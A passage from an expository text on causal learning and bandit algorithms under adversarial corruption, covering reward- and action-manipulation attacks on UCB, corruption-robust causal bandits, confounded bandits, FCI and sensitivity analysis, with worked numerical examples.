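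Yang and colleagues suggest using the method to locate attacks on cloud systems, where an attacker might send corrupted data to the servers without altering their communication protocols. An attacker who does alter the protocols changes a mechanism and not just its noise, so the guarantee no longer applies. The method also needs more environments than changed variables. With data from five environments, it can handle at most four changed variables, and an adversary could change a fifth.

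*Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) treats each experiment as an extra variable, and an arrow from an experiment to an ordinary variable marks that variable as a target. The algorithm samples graphs that fit the data, simulates new records from each, and trains a classifier on those records to recognise arrows. On standard benchmark networks, it found both the graph and the targets more accurately than earlier methods. It assumes, among other things, that nothing influences both the choice of experiment and the variables under study. An adversary who can affect when the experiments happen could break this assumption by getting the agent to force the gauge up only when the pressure is already rising. A coin toss does help here, provided that the agent makes the toss itself and sticks to the result.

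### Accidental and chosen side effects

Accidental side effects mostly slow the agent down. In *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions*, Choo, Shiragur and Uhler (2024) study an agent whose every attempt changes a random set of variables. An attempt "cuts" an arrow if it changes exactly one of the two variables the arrow connects, and a cut reveals the arrow's direction. Suppose every attempt to change the gauge succeeds but also disturbs the pressure 30 per cent of the time. The chance of cutting the arrow between them is 0.7, so the agent needs about 1.4 attempts on average. Even if 90 per cent of attempts disturb the pressure, it needs only ten on average.

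For a graph with n variables, Choo and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected cost is at most about log⁴ n times the minimum needed to confirm the hardest graph in the equivalence class. log⁴ n grows slowly but is already about 80 for 20 variables. The algorithm needs the correct equivalence class to start from, the probability that each action cuts each arrow, and a record of which variables each attempt actually changed.

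An adversary does not have to interfere at random. If it disturbs the pressure at every attempt, the chance of a cut is zero and the agent can experiment forever without learning the direction. Even an adversary that must keep its overall rate of interference low can do this to some of the tests. Suppose an agent tests ten separate arrows equally often. Random side effects in 30 per cent of attempts would slow down all ten tests, but an adversary with the same quota can block three of them completely. It can also conceal what it changed, as the careful adversary did in the boiler example. An agent that has measured its equipment's average error rate can therefore work out how long to keep trying when errors are accidental, but it cannot use that rate to work out whether more attempts will succeed against an adversary.

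### Cheap attacks on trial and error

Many agents experiment in order to earn rewards and don't try to learn a graph at all. In the simplest model, called a bandit, an agent chooses among several options in each round and receives a random reward. It has to balance trying uncertain options against using the one that has done best so far. A popular algorithm, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), chooses the option with the highest value of

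average reward so far + 3σ · √(log t / n)

where t is the current round, n is how often the agent has tried the option, and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. If an option's average is lower than the leader's by a gap g, the agent tries it again only while the bonus exceeds g, which means at most about 9σ² · log t / g² times.

This efficiency means that an adversary can mislead UCB by falsifying few outcomes. Suppose the clinic's agent uses UCB, treatment 0 cures 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 cures 20 per cent. An adversary records every recovery under treatment 0 as a failure. Treatment 0 now seems to cure nobody, so the gap is 0.2 in favour of treatment 1. With σ = 0.5, the agent tries treatment 0 on at most about 780 of a million patients. About 310 of them recover, so the adversary has to falsify only 310 outcomes, or 0.03 per cent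 of the total, to give nearly everyone the worse treatment. For a thousand patients, the same calculation gives about 155 false outcomes, so a thousandfold increase in patients only doubles the number the adversary has to falsify.

When the set of records is fixed, the contamination limit prevents an adversary who controls such a small share of them from hiding such a large difference. A bandit lacks this protection because it collects few records on options that look bad. The adversary controls only a tiny share of all the data, but that share includes every recovery recorded for treatment 0.

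Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that an attacker who doesn't know which option is better can do nearly as well as one who does. The attacker watches the agent's choices and rewards. Whenever the agent tries anything but the attacker's preferred option, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep the chosen option's average below a cautious estimate of the preferred option's average. Over T rounds, the total change to the rewards grows only as log T, both for UCB and for a simpler algorithm that usually picks the option with the best average so far and explores at random less and less often. Raising the preferred option's rewards instead would require a total change proportional to T, because the attacker would have to alter the reward every time the agent chose that option.

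Jun and colleagues tested the attack on bandits with two options, where the attacker preferred the worse one. The simpler algorithm chose it in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. UCB chose it in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 without the attack. The attacker made much of the total change to the rewards near the beginning, when a few large changes were enough to make the agent avoid the better option for a long time. The proof assumes the attacker can change a reward by any amount, which is not always possible. For example, if treatment 1 cured nobody, an adversary could not make treatment 0 look worse by falsifying treatment 0's yes-or-no outcomes.

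An adversary who controls the agent's actions but not its rewards has less freedom. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2020) study an attacker who can replace the agent's choice with another option. The reward is genuine, but the agent credits it to the option it originally chose. Whenever the agent chooses anything except the attacker's preferred option, the attacker substitutes the one that looks worst in the attacker's own record of what really happened. All the other options then appear about as bad as the worst. Over T rounds, the attacker needs to change only about log T actions to make UCB choose the preferred option almost all the time.

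The attack fails if the attacker's preferred option is the worst one available. In the clinic, replacing treatment 0 with treatment 1 only makes the two look equally good. But if the clinic also stocks a placebo that cures 5 per cent of patients, the attacker can substitute it for treatment 0, which makes treatment 1 look better. Each substitution also harms a real patient, unlike a false entry in a log.

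Liu and Lai prove that an attacker who changes only about log T actions over T rounds cannot make UCB choose the worst option in all but a logarithmic number of rounds. UCB still chooses other options at least about T^α times, for any α below 9/(64K), where K is the number of options. This protection is weak in practice. With ten options, α is at most about 0.014, so T^α is only about 1.25 even after ten million rounds.

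### Learning under a corruption budget

No algorithm can withstand unlimited interference, so researchers usually give the adversary a corruption budget C and ask how regret grows with it. Suppose the adversary replaces the rewards with pure noise for the first C rounds. The agent then can't distinguish between two situations with opposite best actions, and in at least one of them it will choose wrongly at least half the time, so its regret must grow at least in proportion to C. A good algorithm should add little more than an amount proportional to C to the regret it would have had without an adversary.

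Liu and Lai achieve this for changed actions. If the adversary can change at most C actions and the agent has tried an option n times, the changes can shift the option's average by at most

(C / n) · (mean reward of the best option − mean reward of the worst)

The agent does not know this difference between best and worst, so it estimates an upper limit from the data. It then adds the largest possible shift in an option's average to UCB's bonus, so that it does not rule out an option until it has tried it too often for the adversary to have spoiled that average. Regret grows in proportion to log T or C, whichever is larger. In simulations with ten options and ten million rounds, the attacker changed up to 2,000 actions and the agent assumed a limit of 3,000. Under attack, the new algorithm performed almost as well as UCB did without one, even when the attacker knew the true rewards.

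The protection worsens results even if nobody attacks, because the algorithm begins by trying every option 2C times. With ten options and a limit C of 3,000, this stage takes 60,000 rounds, a small part of ten million. But a clinic with two treatments and a thousand patients that wants to guard against 100 changed actions must use 400 patients for this stage. Half of them get the worse treatment, so about 40 fewer recover than if all 400 had received the better one.

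Budgets in different papers are not always comparable. Liu and Lai count the actions that the adversary changes after seeing the agent's choice. According to Jun and colleagues, the adversary in a 2018 paper by Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme instead prepares its changes to all the options before the agent chooses, and the budget counts the largest change in each round, whether or not the agent picks that option. Suppose an adversary prepares to spoil treatment 0 in each of 1,000 rounds, but the agent tries it only 20 times. The attack counts as 20 by the first measure and 1,000 by the second. Choosing at random helps the agent when the adversary must move first, because the adversary cannot predict which rounds are worth attacking. UCB's choices follow from its past data, so an adversary that has seen the data can predict them.

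### Robust causal bandits

The bandits so far learn about each option separately, which is wasteful when the options are interventions on a shared causal system. With 13 variables, each of which the agent can change or leave alone, there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible interventions. If each variable is a weighted sum of at most three direct causes plus noise, the agent can predict the results of every intervention from at most 78 weights, 39 for the normal mechanisms and 39 for the changed ones.

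*Robust Causal Bandits for Linear Models* (Yan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) studies this setting with an adversary. The agent knows the graph but not the weights, and its reward is the value of the last variable. In some rounds the true weights differ from their usual values. A budget C limits each variable's total deviation over all rounds, where each round counts the largest deviation under any intervention the agent might have chosen. All three kinds of corruption fit this description. With a swapped action, some variables follow their normal weights when the agent expects the changed ones, or the reverse. A side effect is a deviation in the mechanism of another variable. To the agent, a falsified reward looks like a round in which the weights behind the reward were different.

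Sharing weights also helps the adversary. The normal mechanism of any one variable affects the predictions for all 4,096 interventions that leave that variable alone, so corrupting a single mechanism can spoil half of the agent's predictions. Errors also multiply along causal paths. For an earlier algorithm designed for unchanging systems to withstand corruption, its margins of error would have to be wider by a factor of about C, the adversary's budget, and this factor becomes C^L over a path of L arrows. The guaranteed regret over T rounds is then about C^L · √T, which is no better than choosing wrongly in every round once C reaches T^(1/(2L)). With 100,000 rounds and a longest path of three arrows, that budget is about 7.

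The robust algorithm works as follows:

1. For each variable, it makes two weighted regressions on the variable's direct causes. One uses the rounds in which the agent left the variable alone, and the other uses the rounds in which the agent changed it.
2. It gives each record a weight of 1/C, or 1/(C · ℓ) if that is smaller. Here ℓ measures how unusual the values of the direct causes are compared with earlier records. Unusual records have more influence on a regression, so they get less weight.
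3. It works out which values of the regression weights are plausible given the data and the budget.
4. It chooses the intervention with the highest reward that any plausible values would allow, as UCB does.

The weighting limits the damage the adversary can do. A deviation of size s in one round adds at most a constant times s · ℓ · (weight of the record) to the error, measured in the algorithm's own units. The weight is at most 1/(C · ℓ), so the added error is at most a constant times s/C. The deviations total at most C, so their combined effect is at most a constant, however the adversary spreads them out.

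Yan and colleagues describe this as identifying and filtering out outliers, but the weights depend only on the direct causes and not on whether the variable's own value fits the model. A corrupted record with ordinary-looking causes gets full weight. The real protection is that the agent stays uncertain for longer. For a variable with one direct cause, the margin of error after n records is roughly proportional to the larger of

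1/√n and C/n

With C = 100, the margin after 1,000 records is about 0.1, compared with 0.03 without an adversary. After 10,000 records, both terms are 0.01, and from then on the corruption hardly matters. Adding up these margins over T rounds gives regret that grows roughly as √T + C, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The full bound also depends on the graph. In Yan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), *Improved Bound for Robust Causal Bandits with Linear Models*, the regret is at most of the order

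d^(L − 1/2) · (√T + C)

where d is the largest number of direct causes of any variable, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The 2023 version had an additional factor of √N on √T and N on C, where N is the number of variables. No algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of d^(L/2 − 2) · √T or d^(L/2) · C, whichever is larger. The algorithm is therefore nearly optimal in T and C, but there is still a wide gap in how the bounds depend on the graph. With three direct causes and paths of three arrows, the factor on C is about 16 in the upper bound and 5 in the lower one. The constants also grow if a variable's direct causes nearly always move together, because the agent then finds it hard to separate their effects.

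Over 100,000 rounds, √T is about 316, so a corruption budget C of up to about 316 leaves the order of the regret unchanged. For the earlier algorithm, the limit was about 6. If every deviation has size 1, a budget of 316 corrupts 316 rounds, or 0.3 per cent of the total. Above that budget, regret grows in proportion to C, so an adversary who can corrupt a fixed share of all rounds, however small, can still cause a loss that grows in proportion to T.

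The simulations support the comparison with the earlier algorithm. Over 40,000 rounds, both that algorithm and ordinary UCB started to fail at a corruption budget of 15, and on a graph with 13 variables they were close to the worst possible regret at a budget of 200. The robust algorithm did slightly worse than both when there was almost no corruption but much better otherwise. However, the corruption came in the early rounds and changed which intervention looked best, which Yan and colleagues note is the worst case for the earlier algorithm. They did not test an adversary that had studied the robust algorithm for weak points.

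The guarantee requires the agent to know the graph, the average of each noise term, and either C or an upper limit on C. An overly cautious limit is safe but weakens the guarantee, because the guaranteed regret grows with the limit and not with the actual corruption. The graph is harder to supply. Some causal bandits work without one, but Yan and colleagues note that these have either no regret guarantee or a regret bound that grows with the number of possible interventions. If the agent learns the graph from its own experiments, the adversary can attack those experiments first. Reweighting the records can reduce the estimated strength of a false arrow, but it cannot add a missing arrow or correct one that the adversary has reversed.

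## Hidden common causes and wrong graphs

Even if nobody has tampered with its records or experiments, an agent can choose badly when its causal graph leaves out a cause. A cause is easily left out because people often choose actions for reasons that nobody writes down. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that choices in economic data often correlate with unrecorded causes of the outcome. In the clinic example, the unrecorded cause was age, and a randomised trial would have revealed the better treatment. But an adversary who can observe the hidden cause can make even a properly randomised trial miss important information.

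### The greedy casino

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a casino with two slot machines. The casino has discovered that two things determine which machine a gambler picks: whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. The gamblers don't realise this. Half of them are drunk, and the lights blink half the time, independently of who is playing. The machines have sensors that detect drunkenness, and the casino sets the chance of winning accordingly:

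| Gambler | Lights | Machine the gambler is inclined to play | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Off | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The four situations are equally common, so the average payout depends only on how people choose:

- Gamblers who follow their inclination win with probability (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20)/4 = 0.15.
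- Gamblers who pick a machine at random win with probability 0.30, the average of all eight entries.
- Gamblers who play against their inclination win with probability (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40)/4 = 0.45.

The law requires a payout of at least 0.30. State inspectors recruit gamblers from the casino floor, send each to a random machine, and find that both machines pay exactly 0.30. The casino passes the inspection, but its ordinary customers win half as often as the law intends.

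The inspectors' trial correctly found that P(win | do(machine 1)) and P(win | do(machine 2)) are both 0.30. But a random choice agrees with the gambler's inclination half the time, so the trial averages win rates of 0.15 and 0.45, and the individual rates don't appear in the result. UCB and other standard bandit algorithms fail for the same reason. They compare the machines' average payouts, which are equal, so more rounds only make the tie more certain. In simulations, these algorithms picked the better machine no more often than chance.

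The gap between 0.15 on the casino floor and 0.30 in the trial gives the casino away. If nothing affected both the choice and the outcome, the two figures would match. With only two machines, they are even enough to work out the third figure. Half of the gamblers are inclined to play machine 2, and they win on it with probability 0.15. Let q be the chance that the other half would win on machine 2. The trial result for that machine is then

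0.30 = 0.5 · 0.15 + 0.5 · q

which gives q = 0.45. With three or more machines, the equation has several unknowns, and in general no combination of passive records and ordinary trials determines them.

### Conditioning on the intended action

The remedy is to treat the agent's own inclination as data. Instead of asking which machine pays best on average, the agent asks which machine pays best on the occasions when it is about to play machine 1, and asks the same about machine 2. Bareinboim and colleagues, in their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, describe how an agent can learn this:

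1. It lets its usual decision process run until just before it acts, and notes the intended action. If it changes its mind several times, only the last intention counts.
2. For a number of rounds it then acts at random, and files each result under both the intended and the actual action.
3. After that, it looks up which action has paid best for the current intention, and takes it.

In the casino, the agent's average reward is 0.15 when it follows its intention and 0.45 when it goes against it, so it learns to always switch, without needing to know about the drinks or the lights. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best policy that uses the agent's intention is never worse than the best ordinary one, because an agent can always ignore its intention. If no hidden cause affects both action and outcome, the intention carries no useful information and the two policies do equally well.

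The original paper compared three versions of Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that picks each option with the probability that it is the best given the results so far. Over 1,000 rounds in the casino, the standard version had an average regret of about 150, or 0.15 a round, which is the difference between winning with probability 0.45 and 0.30. A version that recorded its intentions had a regret of 11. A third version also started with the known payouts for following an inclination, so it had only half of the averages to learn, and its regret was below 1.

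In a second game, machine 1 wins more often when gamblers choose for themselves (0.40 against 0.15), but machine 2 wins more often in a randomised trial (0.375 against 0.35). The best policy is again to play against one's inclination, which wins with probability 0.45. The three regrets were 84, 13 and 5.

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that software agents are unlikely to have this problem. A program's interface defines its possible inputs, so a learner with access to the program can find out what causes its choices. If the drinks and the lights were inputs, the learner could record and use them directly. The argument is convincing for a program that chooses alone, but less so when a person proposes the action and the program decides whether to carry it out. In an inventory example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a store manager reacts to conditions that the software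 does not observe. Doing what the manager intends earns an expected reward of 0.1 a step, and doing the opposite earns 0.9. A fully automatic system that never asked what the manager intended would lose the information this gives about those conditions.

In *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, Skalnes (2022) uses the causal graph to work out when ordinary experiments may miss the best policy, and extends the method to sequences of actions. The method is limited in practice because some counterfactuals can't be sampled. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls a counterfactual realisable if physical operations can produce samples of it. In the casino, an agent can intend to play one machine and then play the other, so it can collect the averages it needs. But it can't play both machines at the same moment, so it can't observe how often a gambler who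 loses on one would have won on the other.

### Discovering a graph when causes may be hidden

An agent in the casino can do well without a causal graph, but an agent that plans several steps ahead usually needs one. The PC algorithm can draw false arrows when a common cause is missing from the records. The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm allows for hidden common causes. Like PC, it removes links based on independence tests, but it then runs further tests because hidden causes can leave false links that PC's tests would not remove.

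FCI also draws its conclusions more cautiously, by putting a separate mark at each end of a link:

- An arrowhead at B on the link between A and B means that B does not cause A.
- A plain end at B means that B causes A, perhaps through variables that nobody recorded.
- A circle at B means that the tests leave the question open.

*Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains that the link A ↔ B means A and B share a hidden common cause and neither affects the other. The link A ∘→ B means A may cause B, or a hidden variable may affect both.

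Suppose the boiler's records contain fuel flow, outside temperature, pressure and the gauge reading. Fuel flow and temperature are independent of each other, and both correlate with pressure. The gauge correlates with all three, but among records with the same pressure it is independent of the other two. FCI returns

fuel flow ∘→ pressure ←∘ outside temperature
pressure → gauge

The arrow from pressure to the gauge is definite. It also rules out a hidden common cause of the two, because such a cause would make pressure a collider, and fuel flow and the gauge would then be dependent among records with the same pressure. The link from fuel to pressure is less certain, because an operator might have adjusted the fuel and a valve at the same time. The agent therefore learns that changing the pressure would move the gauge, but not whether more fuel would raise the pressure, which is probably what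 it needed to learn.

Other patterns reveal a hidden cause. For example, hospital records might show that the doctor on duty correlates with the treatment but not with recovery, and that an inherited marker correlates with recovery but not with the treatment. The doctor and the marker are independent, but treatment and recovery correlate. If the treatment worked, the doctor on duty would correlate with recovery too. FCI therefore draws treatment ↔ recovery, and an agent that trusts this graph will not expect the treatment to help.

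FCI's full set of rules recovers the most informative graph possible when given perfect information about independences, according to *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026). It still assumes faithfulness and a graph without loops, as *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (2020) points out. An adversary who can change a test result can therefore mislead FCI in much the same way as PC. If the adversary hides the correlation between A and C in the chain A → B → C, as in the earlier attack on PC, FCI puts arrowheads at B on both links and wrongly rules out B as a cause of C. The circles protect the agent against causes missing from the records, but not against falsified correlations among the recorded variables.

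*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes how users can add outside knowledge by requiring or forbidding particular marks. An engineer who knows that burning fuel heats water can settle the boiler's open link without an experiment. For the circles that remain, the agent can assess whether a hidden cause could plausibly be strong enough to matter.

### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

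Sensitivity analysis starts from a decision and calculates how strong a hidden cause must be to reverse it. In the clinic's records, 25 per cent of the 800 patients on treatment 1 recovered, and none of the 200 on treatment 0. Let r be the share of the 800 who would have recovered on treatment 0, and let s be the share of the 200 who would have recovered on treatment 1. Then

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.2 · 0 + 0.8 · r
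P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8 · 0.25 + 0.2 · s

If the agent knows nothing about r and s, the first probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8 and the second anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. These ranges overlap, so the agent can't tell from the records which treatment is better, but it can tell that treatment 1 cures at most 40 per cent of patients. In *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandit*, Zhang and Bareinboim build bounds of this kind into a bandit algorithm, so that an agent can learn from another agent's records even when hidden causes prevent it from calculating the effects exactly.

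Treatment 0 is the better choice if r is greater than 0.25 + 0.25s. If the 200 patients would not have recovered on either treatment, s is 0, and prescribing treatment 1 is wrong when more than a quarter of the 800 would have recovered on treatment 0. The true value of r is 0.5, even though the recorded recovery rate on treatment 0 is zero. Doctors reserved treatment 0 for the oldest patients, and anyone who knew that would expect a much higher rate among the rest.

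In larger problems it is often easier to describe the hidden cause by two numbers. Suppose it changes the chance of recovery by g under either treatment, and that the shares of patients who have it differ by m between the two treatment groups. It then shifts the recorded difference between the treatments by

g · m

Suppose 60 per cent of patients recover on one treatment and 50 per cent on the other. A hidden cause can reverse this ranking only if g · m is more than 0.10, where g is the cause's effect on the recovery rate and m is the difference in how common the cause is between the two treatment groups. If g is 0.2, m must be more than 0.5, and if g is 0.4, m must be more than 0.25. A cause that changes the recovery rate by less than 10 percentage points can't reverse the ranking, because m can't be more than 1.

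Analysts often judge such figures against the causes they recorded. If age is the strongest recorded cause and shifts the difference by 0.03, a hidden cause would have to be more than three times as influential as age. This comparison is sensible when doctors' habits produced the imbalance, but it means little if an adversary did.

For example, suppose 1,000 patients are split evenly between two treatments, and half of each group is frail. Frailty is unrecorded and lowers the chance of recovery by 0.40, while treatment 0 gives a 0.10 higher chance of recovery than treatment 1. An adversary moves 63 frail patients from treatment 1 to treatment 0 and 63 robust patients the other way. Treatment 0 now has 313 frail patients and treatment 1 has 187, so m is 0.252 and the shift is 0.101. On average, treatment 1 now looks slightly better, even though every record is true.

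When the treatment groups are equal in size and initially balanced, an adversary who reassigns a share f of all patients can create an imbalance of at most 2f, which shifts the result by at most 2fg. In the example, f is 12.6 per cent. If the hospital could limit reassignments to 5 per cent, the shift would be at most 0.04, too little to reverse the ranking. Against an adversary, the agent should base its sensitivity analysis on who can influence the assignments, because the strength of recorded causes doesn't indicate how large a shift an adversary can create.

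### One table, two graphs

If the agent does record the common cause, it can adjust for it by comparing patients within each group and averaging over the groups. Whether it should adjust depends on the graph. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl give the example of doctors who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients. These patients are better nourished and would recover anyway, while poorer patients tend to react badly to the drug. Suppose the records are as follows:

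| Nutrition | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 320 of 400 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Poor | 20 of 100 (20%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| All patients | 340 of 500 (68%) | 240 of 500 (48%) |

An agent whose graph omits nutrition sees only the last row, and concludes that the drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points. But the drug does nothing for well-nourished patients and lowers the rate by 20 points among the others. Half of all patients belong to each group, so the average effect is

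0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · (−0.20) = −0.10

If the agent gives everyone the drug, 500 of 1,000 patients recover, compared with 600 if it gives the drug to nobody.

Now suppose the same table comes from a randomised trial, and that the researchers measured nutrition a month after treatment began. The drug restores patients' appetite, so 80 per cent of those who take it are well nourished, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Nutrition now lies on the causal path from the drug to recovery. The last row gives the correct answer, which is that the drug raises recovery by 20 points. An agent that adjusts for nutrition removes the drug's main benefit from the comparison, arrives at −0.10 again, and rejects a treatment that would have helped 200 more patients in every 1,000 recover. Randomising the drug does not prevent this error, because the agent makes it in the analysis.

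More records would not help the agent decide whether to adjust. Both graphs link every pair of variables, so they are Markov equivalent and can produce exactly the same data. Adjusting for as many variables as possible isn't safer either. The agent needs to know whether nutrition came before or after the drug. In this case, it could learn that from a trustworthy date on each measurement or from an experiment that shows whether the drug changes nutrition.

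### Testing the graph by experiment

Rovai (2026) found in *Who Verifies the Graph?* that a tool-using agent relying on a wrong graph took harmful actions. An agent given a graph by an expert, a database or another program should therefore treat it as advice and test it.

Choo, Gouleakis and Bhattacharyya (2023), in *Active causal structure learning with advice*, study how many experiments this takes. The agent knows the correct Markov equivalence class, and an adviser supplies one graph from that class, which may be wrong. Let ν be the smallest number of single-variable experiments that would confirm the true graph. Their algorithm always finds the true graph, and the number of experiments it needs is at most a constant times

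max(1, log ψ) · ν

Here ψ measures how bad the advice is, from 0 for perfect advice to at most n, the number of variables. With good advice, the agent needs only a constant multiple of the minimum. With the worst advice, the bound is of the same order as log n times ν, the best known guarantee for an agent without advice.

Suppose 1,000 variables form a chain without colliders, so that all the arrows point away from one unknown starting variable. If the agent changes a variable, the neighbour nearer the start does not respond. The agent can therefore halve the number of candidates with each experiment and find the start in at most ten. If an adviser names the right variable, one experiment confirms it. But if the adviser names the wrong end of the chain and the agent tests the variables one by one from there, it may need about 1,000 experiments.

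The algorithm avoids that trap in the following way:

1. It runs the experiments that would confirm the advised graph if the advice were right. Choo and colleagues prove that this takes at most twice as many experiments as confirming the true graph, however bad the advice.
2. If some arrows are still undirected, it searches among the variables near those it has already changed.
3. It widens the search until it knows every direction, but starts a new search only when the number of variables involved has at least squared. The cost of a search grows with the logarithm of that number, so it at least doubles each time, and the earlier searches add little to the cost of the last one.

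In one simulated case with about 1.4 million equivalent graphs, the algorithm beat a search without advice whenever the advice was better than roughly 40 per cent of them. More important for security, a malicious adviser can waste some of the agent's experiments but can't make it accept a false arrow, because the agent determines every arrow's direction from its own results.

That protection depends on strong assumptions. Choo and colleagues assume faithfulness, no hidden common causes, and unlimited data from each experiment. They motivate the problem with software made of many small services, where an operator has a rough idea of which service calls which and can test it by injecting faults. Yet they note that users' behaviour is a hidden common cause in one such system, so their algorithm can't be used on it directly. If someone falsifies the experimental results, the agent may also reject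 good advice.

An agent may also have several candidate models and no reason to prefer any of them. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026) proposes that the agent simulate every available intervention in each model, run the one for which the predictions differ most, discard the models that the result contradicts, and repeat. Suppose X and Y both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Setting X to 3 raises the average of Y to 1.8 if X causes Y, but leaves it at 0 if Y causes X. Setting X to 1 would separate the predictions by only 0.6, so a stronger intervention makes a clearer test, provided it is safe and the models still hold at such values.

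Eslami tested the method on the eight possible ways to direct the arrows in a chain of four variables. It found the true model after 1.5 experiments on average, compared with 2.24 for experiments chosen at random. The advantage came from changing one of the two middle variables first, which never leaves more than two candidates. However, the results had no noise, and half of the candidates contain a collider, so ordinary records could have shown whether the true model was in that half. In harder cases, each experiment can rule out only one candidate, and the agent may need almost as many experiments as there are candidates.

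The method tests only predictions on which the candidate models disagree. If they all omit the same hidden cause, they may agree on a wrong prediction, which the agent then has no reason to test. Eslami recommends adding models with hidden causes to the list and reserving some interventions for a final check. An adversary who can influence the list would try to make all the candidates share the same mistake.

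### What a test costs

The number of trials depends mainly on how far apart the predictions are. Suppose two graphs disagree about whether an action raises the chance of success by g or has no effect, and that this chance is close to 50 per cent. A single yes-or-no outcome then has a variance of about 0.25. If the agent runs n trials with the action and n without it, the standard error of the difference is

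√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

For the predictions to be three standard errors apart, g must equal 3√(0.5/n), so

n = 4.5 / g²

Distinguishing two effects that are 0.20 apart takes about 113 trials per arm, but if they are 0.02 apart it takes 11,250 per arm, or 22,500 in total. In Eslami's general guarantee, the required sample also grows as one over the square of the gap.

If the two predictions are three standard errors apart, an agent that accepts whichever is closer to the result will still be wrong about 7 per cent of the time. Quadrupling the number of trials, to 450 per arm for the larger gap and 45,000 for the smaller one, would reduce this to about 0.1 per cent.

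The agent also loses successes during the trials, because half of them use the worse option. With 4.5/g² trials per arm, it loses about 4.5/g successes, or 23 for a gap of 0.20 and 225 for a gap of 0.02. If the agent skips the test and its graph is wrong, it loses g successes per decision. For the 0.02 gap, the test therefore makes up for the successes lost in the trials after about 11,250 later decisions if the graph is certainly wrong, and after about 112,500 if there is a 10 per cent chance that it is wrong. A small clinic will never treat that many patients, but a system that makes a million decisions a year would lose 20,000 successes a year by acting on the wrong graph, so it should run the test.

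Small errors are therefore attractive to an adversary, because they take a lot of data to detect and the losses add up over many decisions. Large errors are much easier to find if the agent runs the right experiment. In the casino, winning probabilities of 0.15 and 0.45 are three standard errors apart after 38 rounds each, so an agent that tries both machines under both intentions needs about 150 rounds to detect the difference. The inspectors could have repeated their trial indefinitely without detecting it. This calculation assumes that the casino doesn't change its payouts, but the casino could swap the two columns of its table once enough customers started playing against their inclinations.

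## Adversaries that respond to the agent

Suppose the casino swaps its payouts whenever customers change how they play. Its payout rule then depends on their policy. Most causal methods assume this cannot happen, because they treat a change in the agent's policy as replacing one mechanism and leaving all the others unchanged.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) divides the assumption that causal mechanisms are independent into two parts: changing one mechanism does not change any other, and knowing one mechanism reveals nothing about another. Both parts are plausible in physics. For example, countries differ in how much high ground they have, but altitude affects air temperature in the same way in all of them. The assumption fails when someone in the environment watches the agent and has a stake in what it does.

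### Mechanisms that adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is in the right one with probability 0.9 and in the left one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. If the cheese is instead placed on the right only 10 per cent of the time, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this goes left. Its decision rule changes in response to the new placement of the cheese, without anyone altering the rule directly.

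The independence assumption therefore fails for any mechanism that is an agent's decision rule or that matters to an agent's choice. Kenton and colleagues expect this to affect sociological data and the data that reinforcement learning agents generate during training. It also affects any agent under attack. If the agent's policy matters to an adversary, changing the policy will change what the adversary does.

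Some attackers adapt only slowly. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat does not adjust if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, so it isn't an agent by their definition. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as one. Similarly, a malicious program with a fixed script is a constant part of the environment, and an agent can learn its behaviour as it would learn that of any other mechanism. If the program's author rewrites the script after each failure, the two together respond to the agent, but only as fast as the author works.

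The first two theorems of Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not influence the environment, so they do not cover opponents that respond to the agent. A model of such opponents must include their decisions as well as the agent's.

### Who knows about the intervention

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) models interactions between players as a causal game, which is a causal graph where some variables are players' decisions and others are their payoffs. A second layer of variables represents the mechanisms that determine the variables in the first, including each player's decision rule. An arrow runs from a mechanism to a decision rule if the player would take that mechanism into account when choosing the rule.

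The main example is a hiring game. An applicant is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. The only information available to the firm's hiring software is whether the applicant has a degree. The applicant gains 5 from getting the job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker.

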